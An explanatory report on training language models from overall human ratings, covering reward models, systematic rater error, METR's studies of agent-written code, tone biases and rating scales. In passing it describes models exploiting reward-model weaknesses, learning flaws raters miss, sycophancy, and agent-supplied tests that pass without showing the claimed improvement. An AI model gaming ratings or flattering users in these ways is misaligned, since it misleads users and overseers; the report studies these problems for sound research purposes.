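# Learning from overall human ratings of AI outputs that cannot be checked one by one

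## What an overall rating is and when nothing better is available

An overall rating is a single judgment of a whole piece of AI output, such as a thumbs up, a grade or a choice between two answers. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect these ratings from people and train the models to get better ones. They rely on human raters most for work that no program can grade.

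A two-page summary of a research paper is work of that kind. Suppose a language model summarizes a paper about a trial of after-school tutoring at forty schools, where average test scores rose only because of very large gains at three of them. A program can check that the summary is two pages long, names the right paper and contains only numbers that appear in the paper. A summary can pass all of those checks and still omit that the rise came from three schools, which is probably the fact a school board most needs.

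Comparing the text with a reference text doesn't help much either, because the usual automatic measures count the words the two share. "Tutoring raised scores" shares three words with "tutoring never raised scores", which contradicts it, and none with "pupils did better with the extra lessons", which means roughly the same. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback in text generation, report that such measures often fail to track the quality people perceive, particularly after developers have heavily optimised a model for them. So somebody has to read the summary and decide whether it is good.

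An overall rating is usually a fallback. If developers could write the goal down as a formula, they could train on the formula and skip the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often yields behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy people. Developers could also have people demonstrate the task for the model to imitate, but that fails where people can recognise good work and can't produce it. A third option is to wait for the outcome and see whether the school board decided well. That is slow, and for some tasks dangerous, such as finding out whether an AI system is safe by releasing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie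 Griffin, 2026) suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes some tasks so difficult to supervise.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike and treats it as a spectrum.

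Many tasks that look clearly defined have parts that require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, someone or something still has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a given transcript. Similarly, tests can show that a code change runs, but not that the next programmer will be able to work with it.

A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. It is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses easily, and a model can learn from their answers. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and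 Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If those nineteenth-century physicists had graded essays on light, they would have agreed with each other and marked down the right answer. Agreement among experts is therefore poor evidence that a task is easy to supervise. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test and later work exposed the mistake, but a rater with a summary and ten minutes gets no such correction.

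The tutoring summary is a piece of writing, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise, meaning that people can give a reliable training signal on it. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, a short note by someone who uses language models for comments on philosophical drafts, gives a reason for doubt. It is easy to observe whether a writer likes a suggestion, however messy the taste behind it, but much harder to observe whether the suggestion helps the eventual readers form more sensible views. The two may be only weakly correlated, and in some contexts negatively correlated.

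The doubt seems right, and it means that a kind of text has no fixed place on the spectrum. Raters can supervise a summary if the aim is for it to read well, but if the aim is for a school board to understand the trial, they may not be able to, at least without reading the paper. Bowkis and colleagues also note that some tasks are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else.

Progress on hard fuzzy tasks has been slow. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had spent a good part of 2025 on them without getting far. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. He also thinks a carefully refined list of criteria could replace direct judgement in some areas of research.

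### Two things that "coarse" can mean

People often call overall ratings coarse, which can mean two things. A rating can have few possible values, such as good or bad. It can also be a single verdict on an output with many parts and qualities. These properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a developer can change either one without changing the other.

Fernandes and colleagues illustrate the range of formats with a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese", which a machine translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A rater could give this translation a score of 0.7. Although a continuous scale allows fine distinctions, nobody could tell from the score that the translation has turned praise into an insult. A professional translator marking errors would flag "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency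 error. This method uses only a few categories but gives the developer far more useful information.

| | One verdict on the whole output | Separate verdicts on parts or qualities |
|---|---|---|
| **Few values** | Good or bad; A better than B | Each sentence marked right or wrong |
| **Many values** | A score of 0.7 | Fluency 1, relevance 0.7 |

A rating is "coarse" if it has few possible values and "overall" if it gives a single verdict on the whole output. The thumbs up is both. A finer scale would let the rater of the tutoring summary express a stronger or weaker opinion, but she would still have nowhere to write that the three schools are missing.

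### The training loop

Training on overall ratings runs in a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt, here a request for a two-page summary of the tutoring paper, and writes two or more candidate summaries. A rater reads them and picks the best one or grades each. Developers use many such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict a score for any summary, including ones no person has read. They then adjust the policy so that its summaries get higher predicted scores, and the adjusted policy writes the next candidates.

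The reward model is needed because people are too slow and too expensive to judge everything the policy does during training. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that adjusts the policy, can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model supplied the rest. Because the policy trains on a prediction of what raters would think, it inherits both the raters' mistakes and the reward model's. In the same experiments, collecting new comparisons throughout training improved the results and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

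Learning from comparisons is older than that paper. Psychologists had used paired comparisons for measurement since the 1920s, and around 2011 and 2012 several groups applied them to reinforcement learning, in small settings with hand-coded features or simulated raters. Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose one, called them equal or declined to compare them. About an hour of rating taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula. The team used comparisons because people found them easier than numerical scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted. By 2022 other groups had applied the approach to summaries and to following written instructions.

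Documents take longer to compare than clips. Raters typically took three to five seconds to choose between clips, so the 700 comparisons the team used for each robot task come to roughly 47 minutes at four seconds each. If comparing a pair of two-page summaries takes ten minutes, 700 comparisons take about 117 hours. A two-second clip also shows nearly everything a rater needs to see, but the worst flaw in the tutoring summary is a missing fact, which a rater can't learn from the summary itself.

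### From choices to scores

Raters disagree, so the loop needs a way to turn scattered choices into scores. Let the preference probability $p$ be the probability that a careful rater, drawn from the population of raters, prefers summary A to summary B. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, gives each output one score $s$ and makes $p$ depend only on the difference between the two scores:

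$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and $p = 1/(1 + 0.449) = 0.69$, so about 69 out of 100 careful raters should choose A. We can also calculate the difference in scores from the raters' choices. If they split 69 to 31, the difference is $\ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8$. This is essentially how a reward model gets scores from choices.

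These scores work like Elo ratings in chess, with a difference of 0.8 corresponding to about 139 Elo points. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 predict the same choices as any other pair 0.8 apart. A summary that wins most of its comparisons may only have been compared with bad ones, and nobody can tell from the comparisons alone whether any of them was fit to send to the school board.

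Having one score per output is convenient. If a new summary C has a score of −0.1, the model predicts that 62% of raters prefer B to C and 79% prefer A to C, even if no one has compared A with C. But this assumes that a single scale fits everybody, and Fernandes and colleagues warn that a single function may not capture the contradictory feedback that different people give on the same output. A predicted preference of 0.69 for A over B could mean that every rater leans mildly towards A and would choose it about two times in three. It could also mean that 69% of raters firmly want plain language and the other 31% firmly want technical detail. The score difference is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second it might be better to write two summaries.

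### Random and systematic error

Raters also make mistakes, and what a developer can do about them depends on the kind of mistake. Random errors, such as a wrong click or a hurried reading, don't consistently favour either output. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the right choice is. With a preference probability of 0.69, the expected share of votes for A becomes 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.671. Random answers move the expected share towards one half but not past it, so they don't change which output is expected to win.

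Collecting more ratings reduces this kind of error. Suppose A is the better summary and each rater independently has a 69% chance of picking it. The majority of three raters will then be right 77% of the time, and the majority of nine will be right 89% of the time.

Now suppose that B reads more smoothly because it leaves out the three schools. A is still the better summary, but 69% of careful raters prefer B. By the same arithmetic, a majority of three raters picks the wrong summary 77% of the time, a majority of nine 89%, and a majority of a hundred almost always. The error is systematic, so extra ratings only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The reward model then learns to reward the omission, and training moves the policy towards flaws that raters fail to notice.

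Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains what this means in practice for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Enough samples of a judge's answers make it possible to correct for random errors, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the only solution is to ask different questions. For the tutoring summary, that might mean replacing "which is better?" with "did the gains occur at most of the schools?" and having the judge consult the paper to answer.

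The causes of systematic error are mostly ordinary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and individual priors in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, raise the same concern about people who check the work of models more capable than themselves. AISI gives the example of a judge who has only read a piece of code and so can't tell whether it will run. That task is crisp, and running the code would settle much of the question, but a rater who only reads it can still err in the same direction every time.

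Whether one person's peculiar priors cause systematic error depends on how the rating is divided. If a single rater who prefers bullet points judges every summary, her preference is a systematic error and the policy will learn to use bullet points. Most of this error cancels when two hundred raters with unrelated preferences share the work. AISI proposes research on pooling raters in this way and on giving more weight to confident answers. Pooling can't correct a blind spot that everyone shares, and hardly any lay reader would guess that three schools were missing.

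Agreement between raters therefore measures random error but reveals little about systematic error. Finding systematic error requires a better judgement for comparison, and it assumes, as AISI does explicitly, that the output has a true quality that raters can get wrong. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure the rate of systematic error when many questions have no known answers. One reply was that teams of people with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers. For example, a developer could give an education statistician the paper, the two summaries and a full day, and then see how often the ten-minute raters had reached the same verdict.

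## How people reach an overall verdict, and what they miss

Code is useful for studying overall verdicts because researchers can compare them with test results on the same work. A program can run tests on a code change, and the people who run the project, called maintainers, can read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project's official code. A merge decision is an overall rating with two possible values. Maintainers have reason to take it seriously because they have to maintain the code they accept. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has compared test results with human verdicts twice.

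### Changes that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as an agent that could run commands and edit files over many steps. METR then ran the original human developer's tests, which the agent hadn't seen. The agent's changes passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

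METR's staff also reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and asked whether the project could merge each one without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15. The reviewers recorded five types of failure, and a single change could have several:

| Type of failure | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
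| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The tests were reasonably good at detecting changes that didn't work. But the other four types of failure were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed. Every change had at least three of the five types. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

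None of the 15 changes was good enough to merge, but only four had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have strict standards that smaller projects might not share.

### How much of a rejection is noise

METR fixed several of these problems in a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Apart from a small sample used as a check, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejections. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had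 written each change, though it concedes that the style may have revealed this for some of them.

METR also included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. But when METR asked how close each change was to being mergeable, they rated about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. So they rejected some changes that they thought were nearly ready. A yes-or-no verdict is least stable for work close to the threshold for acceptance, where a small difference in strictness can change the verdict.

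METR used the 68% as a baseline for the AI-written changes. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was about 35 points, so noise in the maintainers' decisions could account for almost a third of the gap. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes even after allowing for noise. The results were similar when METR ignored the merge decision and instead counted a change as accepted if it was rated at least 80% of the way there.

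The adjustment is rough. It treats the rejected human changes as mistakes by the maintainers, although standards may have risen since the projects merged them. Some maintainers may also have recognised a human change, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. With a sample of only 47, sampling error alone puts the true baseline between about 55% and 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

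Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Let $g$ be the share of a model's changes that are good, and suppose that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% then means

$$0.34 = 0.68g + 0.10(1-g)$$

which gives $g = 0.41$ instead of 0.50. Maintainers do accept some changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement and nine either made no significant difference or made performance worse. Agents had supplied tests with 28 fixes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code. A maintainer can't see speed by reading, and a passing test of that sort provides no evidence of it.

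The adjusted gap in METR's study varied a lot between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so it is impossible to tell whether their results reflect how strict the project is or how strict that maintainer is.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model tested dates from autumn 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. The closest later work is a benchmark from the company Cognition, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers helped define what a mergeable change would look like,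 which took about 40 hours per task. But maintainers don't give a verdict on each new change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each change is graded against a weighted list of criteria, and failing any essential one gives a score of zero. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often a maintainer's overall verdict would differ from the score.

### Cues that change the verdict

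METR had good reason to hide who wrote each change, because knowing that AI wrote a change can lower a reviewer's rating of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers gave a lower rating if AI had written the change and 21 gave a higher one. For added tests, 81 gave a lower rating and 39 a higher one. The study found no evidence that experienced reviewers differed from inexperienced ones.

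These are survey answers, and people don't always do what they say they would. But maintainers do sometimes reject real changes on this basis. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists cases in which maintainers gave no reason for closing a change except that it looked AI-generated. They closed most of the changes in that study without comment. The submitter's reputation may matter too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects were more likely to accept AI-written security changes from people with a stronger record of accepted work, although those people may also have submitted better changes.

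Caring about authorship can be reasonable. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) wanted somebody who could explain a change and take responsibility for it, and AI authorship is relevant to that. But authorship is a bad cue for training, because a model can get better ratings by making its code look less like a model's without making it better.

Tone has a similar effect on written answers. The most detailed evidence on it here is from 2023, so it concerns models that are now old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters recruited online saw the answers without the instructions and marked whether each contained a factual error. The three researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers carefully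 themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Tone the model had to use | Online raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the raters found the fewest. The raters flagged about one assertive answer for every 11 in which the researchers found an error. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers' figures are estimates, and each percentage rests on about 60 answers at most, because the 300 answers covered five instructions. Still, the gap between researchers and raters changed as one would expect if a confident tone makes people less suspicious.

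Suppose a rater compares two summaries of the tutoring trial, "the programme raised scores" and "the average rose, but three schools account for most of the gain". A busy rater could easily mistake the qualification for weakness. In the experiment, answers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. That doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may sound more confident, but answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings.

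Answers in complex language also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.53). This cue may not have misled raters much, because the researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers written in complex language and 25% of those in simple language.

Hosking and colleagues also examined what went into the overall scores. One group of raters scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source material did. An overall score may therefore give too little weight to the tutoring summary's worst flaw, which is what it leaves out of the source.

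A rater's view of one quality can affect her judgement of the others, even when she scores each one separately. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In the same experiment, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less accurate and more self-contradictory. The question doesn't affect whether an answer's statements are true, and the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a quick impression that the answer was bad and then found faults to match.

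Raters in the study preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. This preference is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Formatting could have a similar effect, since headings and bullet points make an answer look organised whether or not it is. The tone experiment didn't test this, because it only checked whether answers followed the requested format.

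Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that training on people's preferences can lead models to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth, a tendency called sycophancy. A school board member who already supports tutoring may prefer the summary that omits the three schools both because it sounds more certain and because it agrees with their view.

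### Verdicts from people who know the answer

More expertise and more time should help with many of these problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this thoroughly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personalities of language models and the other about detecting when a model's accuracy falls because its data have changed. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

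The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 and the data paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Although the literature review and the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble impressed them, they objected mainly to lapses in judgement. The agent working on changed data had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Somebody who had only checked that the experiments ran and the numbers matched would have missed this error.

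The agents had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. But the reviewers listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as roughly equal. They mostly added caveats when they should have redesigned the research. This is an argument for overall verdicts, because a person who has to decide whether a paper is any good must also decide which of its faults matter.

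The evidence is still thin, because it comes from two papers and a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and had co-written the study. Some of this could have lowered the scores, given how code reviewers say they react to AI authorship. It probably didn't make good papers look bad, because the objections were specific and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews for others to check. But since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

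### How often raters agree

Kirgis and colleagues used the original authors partly because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

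Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, and they disagree about 250. Then both committees accept 125 papers, and each accepts another 125 that the other rejects, which is half of its choices.

The committees agree on 75% of papers in this example, which sounds respectable until one works out what luck would produce. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

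$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.33$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend using a measure that corrects for chance instead of raw percentages. They suggest Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa if several raters judge every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if each rater judges only some items.

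Agreement values from different measures are risky to compare. Hosking and colleagues report agreement from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, but they used Gwet's AC1, which can give much higher values than Cohen's kappa when one rating is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of answers as wrong and agree on 94% of all answers. The same ratings then give an AC1 of 0.93 but a kappa of only 0.37. The raters agree that most answers are fine, but of every five answers that one rater flags, the other flags only two. This low overlap matters more when the goal is to find errors.

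Raters also disagree with themselves. A developer can measure this by showing a rater the same pair of outputs again some weeks later, in the opposite order, and checking whether she makes the same choice. METR's maintainers saw many issues several times, but with a different change each time, so that study can't show whether they would have repeated their verdicts.

Asking raters to judge the same items twice can separate uncertainty from taste. If 69% of votes favour summary A over summary B, two randomly chosen raters will agree $0.69^2 + 0.31^2 = 57\%$ of the time, whether the split comes from a mild lean that everyone shares or from firm but different tastes. When a rater judges the pair again, however, she will repeat her first choice only 57% of the time if the lean is mild and shared, but every time if her taste is firm. Real raters will fall somewhere in between. Some will remember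 their first answer, so the test works best with a long gap between the two judgments.

When people have firm and different tastes, there may be no mistake to correct. Kraus and Kroll call disagreement noise when it hides the right answer and signal when it reveals real differences between people. If two raters report different numbers of schools in the tutoring summary, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether the summary should explain the statistics, they may both be right about what they need. In the second case, a majority vote would discard the minority's preference, so it is better to keep the full split of votes.

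A developer can always raise agreement among raters by writing stricter definitions, but that may make the ratings worse. Kraus and Kroll describe UCLA researchers who worked hard to get their raters to agree on how to classify violence on television. They succeeded, but their definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

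### Choosing raters, time and instructions

Who should rate depends on what the developer wants to know. School board members can best judge whether they can follow the tutoring summary, but an education statistician can better judge whether it describes the trial fairly. Averaging their verdicts would be a mistake, because a misleading summary could then score well by being clear. It makes more sense to have the statistician reject misleading summaries and ask the board members to choose among the rest.

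Attentive raters still need knowledge and time to find errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters gave the lower score to answers to the wrong question over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, but they still missed most of the factual errors. They were paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they were supposed to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven types of error, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

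A sensible way to set the rating time is to estimate how long a competent person needs to find the worst error the developer wants to catch. For the tutoring summary, that means reading the results section of the paper, which might take an hour. For this kind of error, one slow rating is more useful than six quick ones. Suppose a rater with an hour notices the missing schools 70% of the time and a rater with ten minutes notices them 10% of the time. The developer could use the same hour of rating time for six ten-minute raters, but the chance that a majority of them notice the omission is about 0.1%. The chance that at least one notices is 47%, but that only helps if someone follows up a single objection.

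Long tasks tire people, and tired people make mistakes. Kraus and Kroll advise keeping tasks short or dividing them into small pieces. If each rating takes an hour, that probably means rating two or three summaries a day, with breaks between them.

The instructions should say what the output is for. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave overall scores to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with each answer. That is a fair way to ask about satisfaction, but it invites raters to reward a pleasing answer. For the tutoring summary, a better question is whether a school board that read only this summary would understand where the gains came from. Any wording will influence the verdict. When raters in the study had to look for specific errors first, their overall scores depended more on those errors. A developer can use this effect by asking raters to check the paper's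 main result before giving a verdict, if that result is what matters most.

It also helps to hide which model or person wrote each output, remove obvious signs of its origin and vary the order. Raters need practice before they start, and a small pilot will show where the instructions confuse them. The pilot should include a few human-written summaries that a school board has already used successfully, as METR included human-written code. If raters reject a third of those, the developer should find out why before paying for ten thousand more ratings.

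## Choosing a rating scale

Once a developer has chosen raters and written their instructions, the next decision is what answers the raters can give. They can call an output good or bad, choose the better of two outputs, choose one and add how much better it is, or give each output a grade, say from 1 to 7. These scales demand different things of the rater and support different comparisons:

| Scale | What the rater decides | What a developer can learn | What stays unknown |
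|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Whether the output meets a standard | The share of outputs that are acceptable | Which of two good outputs is better |
| Choice between two | Which output is better | The order of outputs for the same request | Whether any of them is acceptable |
| Choice with strength | Which is better, and by how much | The order, and which gaps are large | Whether any of them is acceptable |
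| Grade | Where the output falls on a scale | Order, gaps and acceptability, even across requests | Small differences, unless raters use the scale alike |

Suppose the developer also has summaries of a paper about school meals. Raters can sensibly choose between two summaries of the tutoring trial, but asking them whether a tutoring summary is better than a school-meals summary is odd. So if raters only make choices, the developer can't find out which paper the model summarizes worse. The developer can find this out from grades or good-or-bad labels, as long as raters apply the same standard to both papers.

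Some projects give raters more options than picking the better of two outputs. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, also let raters answer "both good" or "both bad". These answers show whether raters thought the outputs were good, but only for pairs without a winner, because a rater who picks A may still think A is bad.

Choices can also take much longer to collect, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of outputs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to grade and compare the same works. Each specialist graded 50 paintings, which make 1,225 possible pairs, and compared 612 of those pairs. The group spent about 7 hours grading and about 108 hours comparing. Comparing took longer mostly because it required more judgments,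 since a typical specialist needed 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair. The gap is smaller when raters only compare a handful of outputs for the same request. For five summaries of one paper, a rater would give five grades, or make ten choices to compare every pair.

### What few grades lose

A good-or-bad label is most informative when about half of the outputs are good, where it carries one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If 95% of outputs are good, the average label carries only 0.29 bits, because the developer could nearly always have guessed it. These labels therefore become less useful for further training as a model improves, unless raters apply a higher standard.

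A plain choice loses information in a different way. Suppose the preference probability for summary A over summary B is 0.6. If the developer records each choice as 1 for A and 0 for B, the labels average 0.6 and have a variance of

$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

Now let raters choose from five levels, recorded as 0 (A is worse), 0.25 (slightly worse), 0.5 (the same), 0.75 (slightly better) and 1 (better). Suppose 60% of them answer "the same" and 40% answer "slightly better". The average is still $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, so these labels are also unbiased, but their variance is much lower:

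$$0.6 \times (0.5 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.75 - 0.6)^2 = 0.015$$

This is one sixteenth of 0.24, so the developer needs one sixteenth as many labels for the same precision. Estimating the preference probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes 96 plain choices or 6 five-level labels.

That is the best case, because every rater picked one of the two levels closest to 0.6. If 60% had answered "better" and 40% "worse", the average would still be 0.6, but the variance would be 0.24 again and the extra levels would not have helped. A three-level scale gives much of the benefit. If 80% of raters answer "the same" and 20% answer "better", the variance is 0.04, and 16 labels are enough.

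### Finer labels for a reward model

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn this argument into a general theory in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They assume that the labels for any pair average to the preference probability, whichever scale the raters use. They call this assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight.

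If the assumption holds, and the developer trains the reward model in the usual way, then every scale leads to the same result given unlimited labels. With a limited number, Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never make a reward model more prone to fitting noise than binary labels do. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a type of model can match random data. The result holds because a developer can turn any finer label into a binary one by tossing a weighted coin, which adds noise but no information. For example, each 0.75 becomes a 1 three times out of four and a 0 otherwise. But the proof only establishes that finer labels are at least as good on this measure, so a developer still needs an experiment to find out how much they help.

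For their experiment, Liu and colleagues took pairs of answers from a public dataset and used a strong existing reward model to estimate each pair's preference probability. They then drew labels at random to match that probability, using two, three or five levels. A fourth set of labels, which they call the oracle, gave the exact probability. They trained two small reward models five times on each set. The table gives the average share of pairs that the reward models ranked correctly, both on pairs held out from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark:

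| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The scale made little difference on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench, adding a third level improved accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points for both models. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other. So "about the same" may be the most useful option to add to a simple choice between two outputs.

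Developers often discard such ties because the standard way of training on choices doesn't accommodate them. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and varied the share that were ties. Reward models trained with 25% to 75% ties ranked slightly more held-out pairs correctly than those trained with none, but ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench scores. Ties had a larger effect on overconfidence, as measured by log loss (lower is better, and always predicting a 50% chance gives 0.69). Without ties, the two reward models had losses of 1.04 and 6.48, even though they ranked over 92% of held-out pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Training only on ties failed because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every output the same score.

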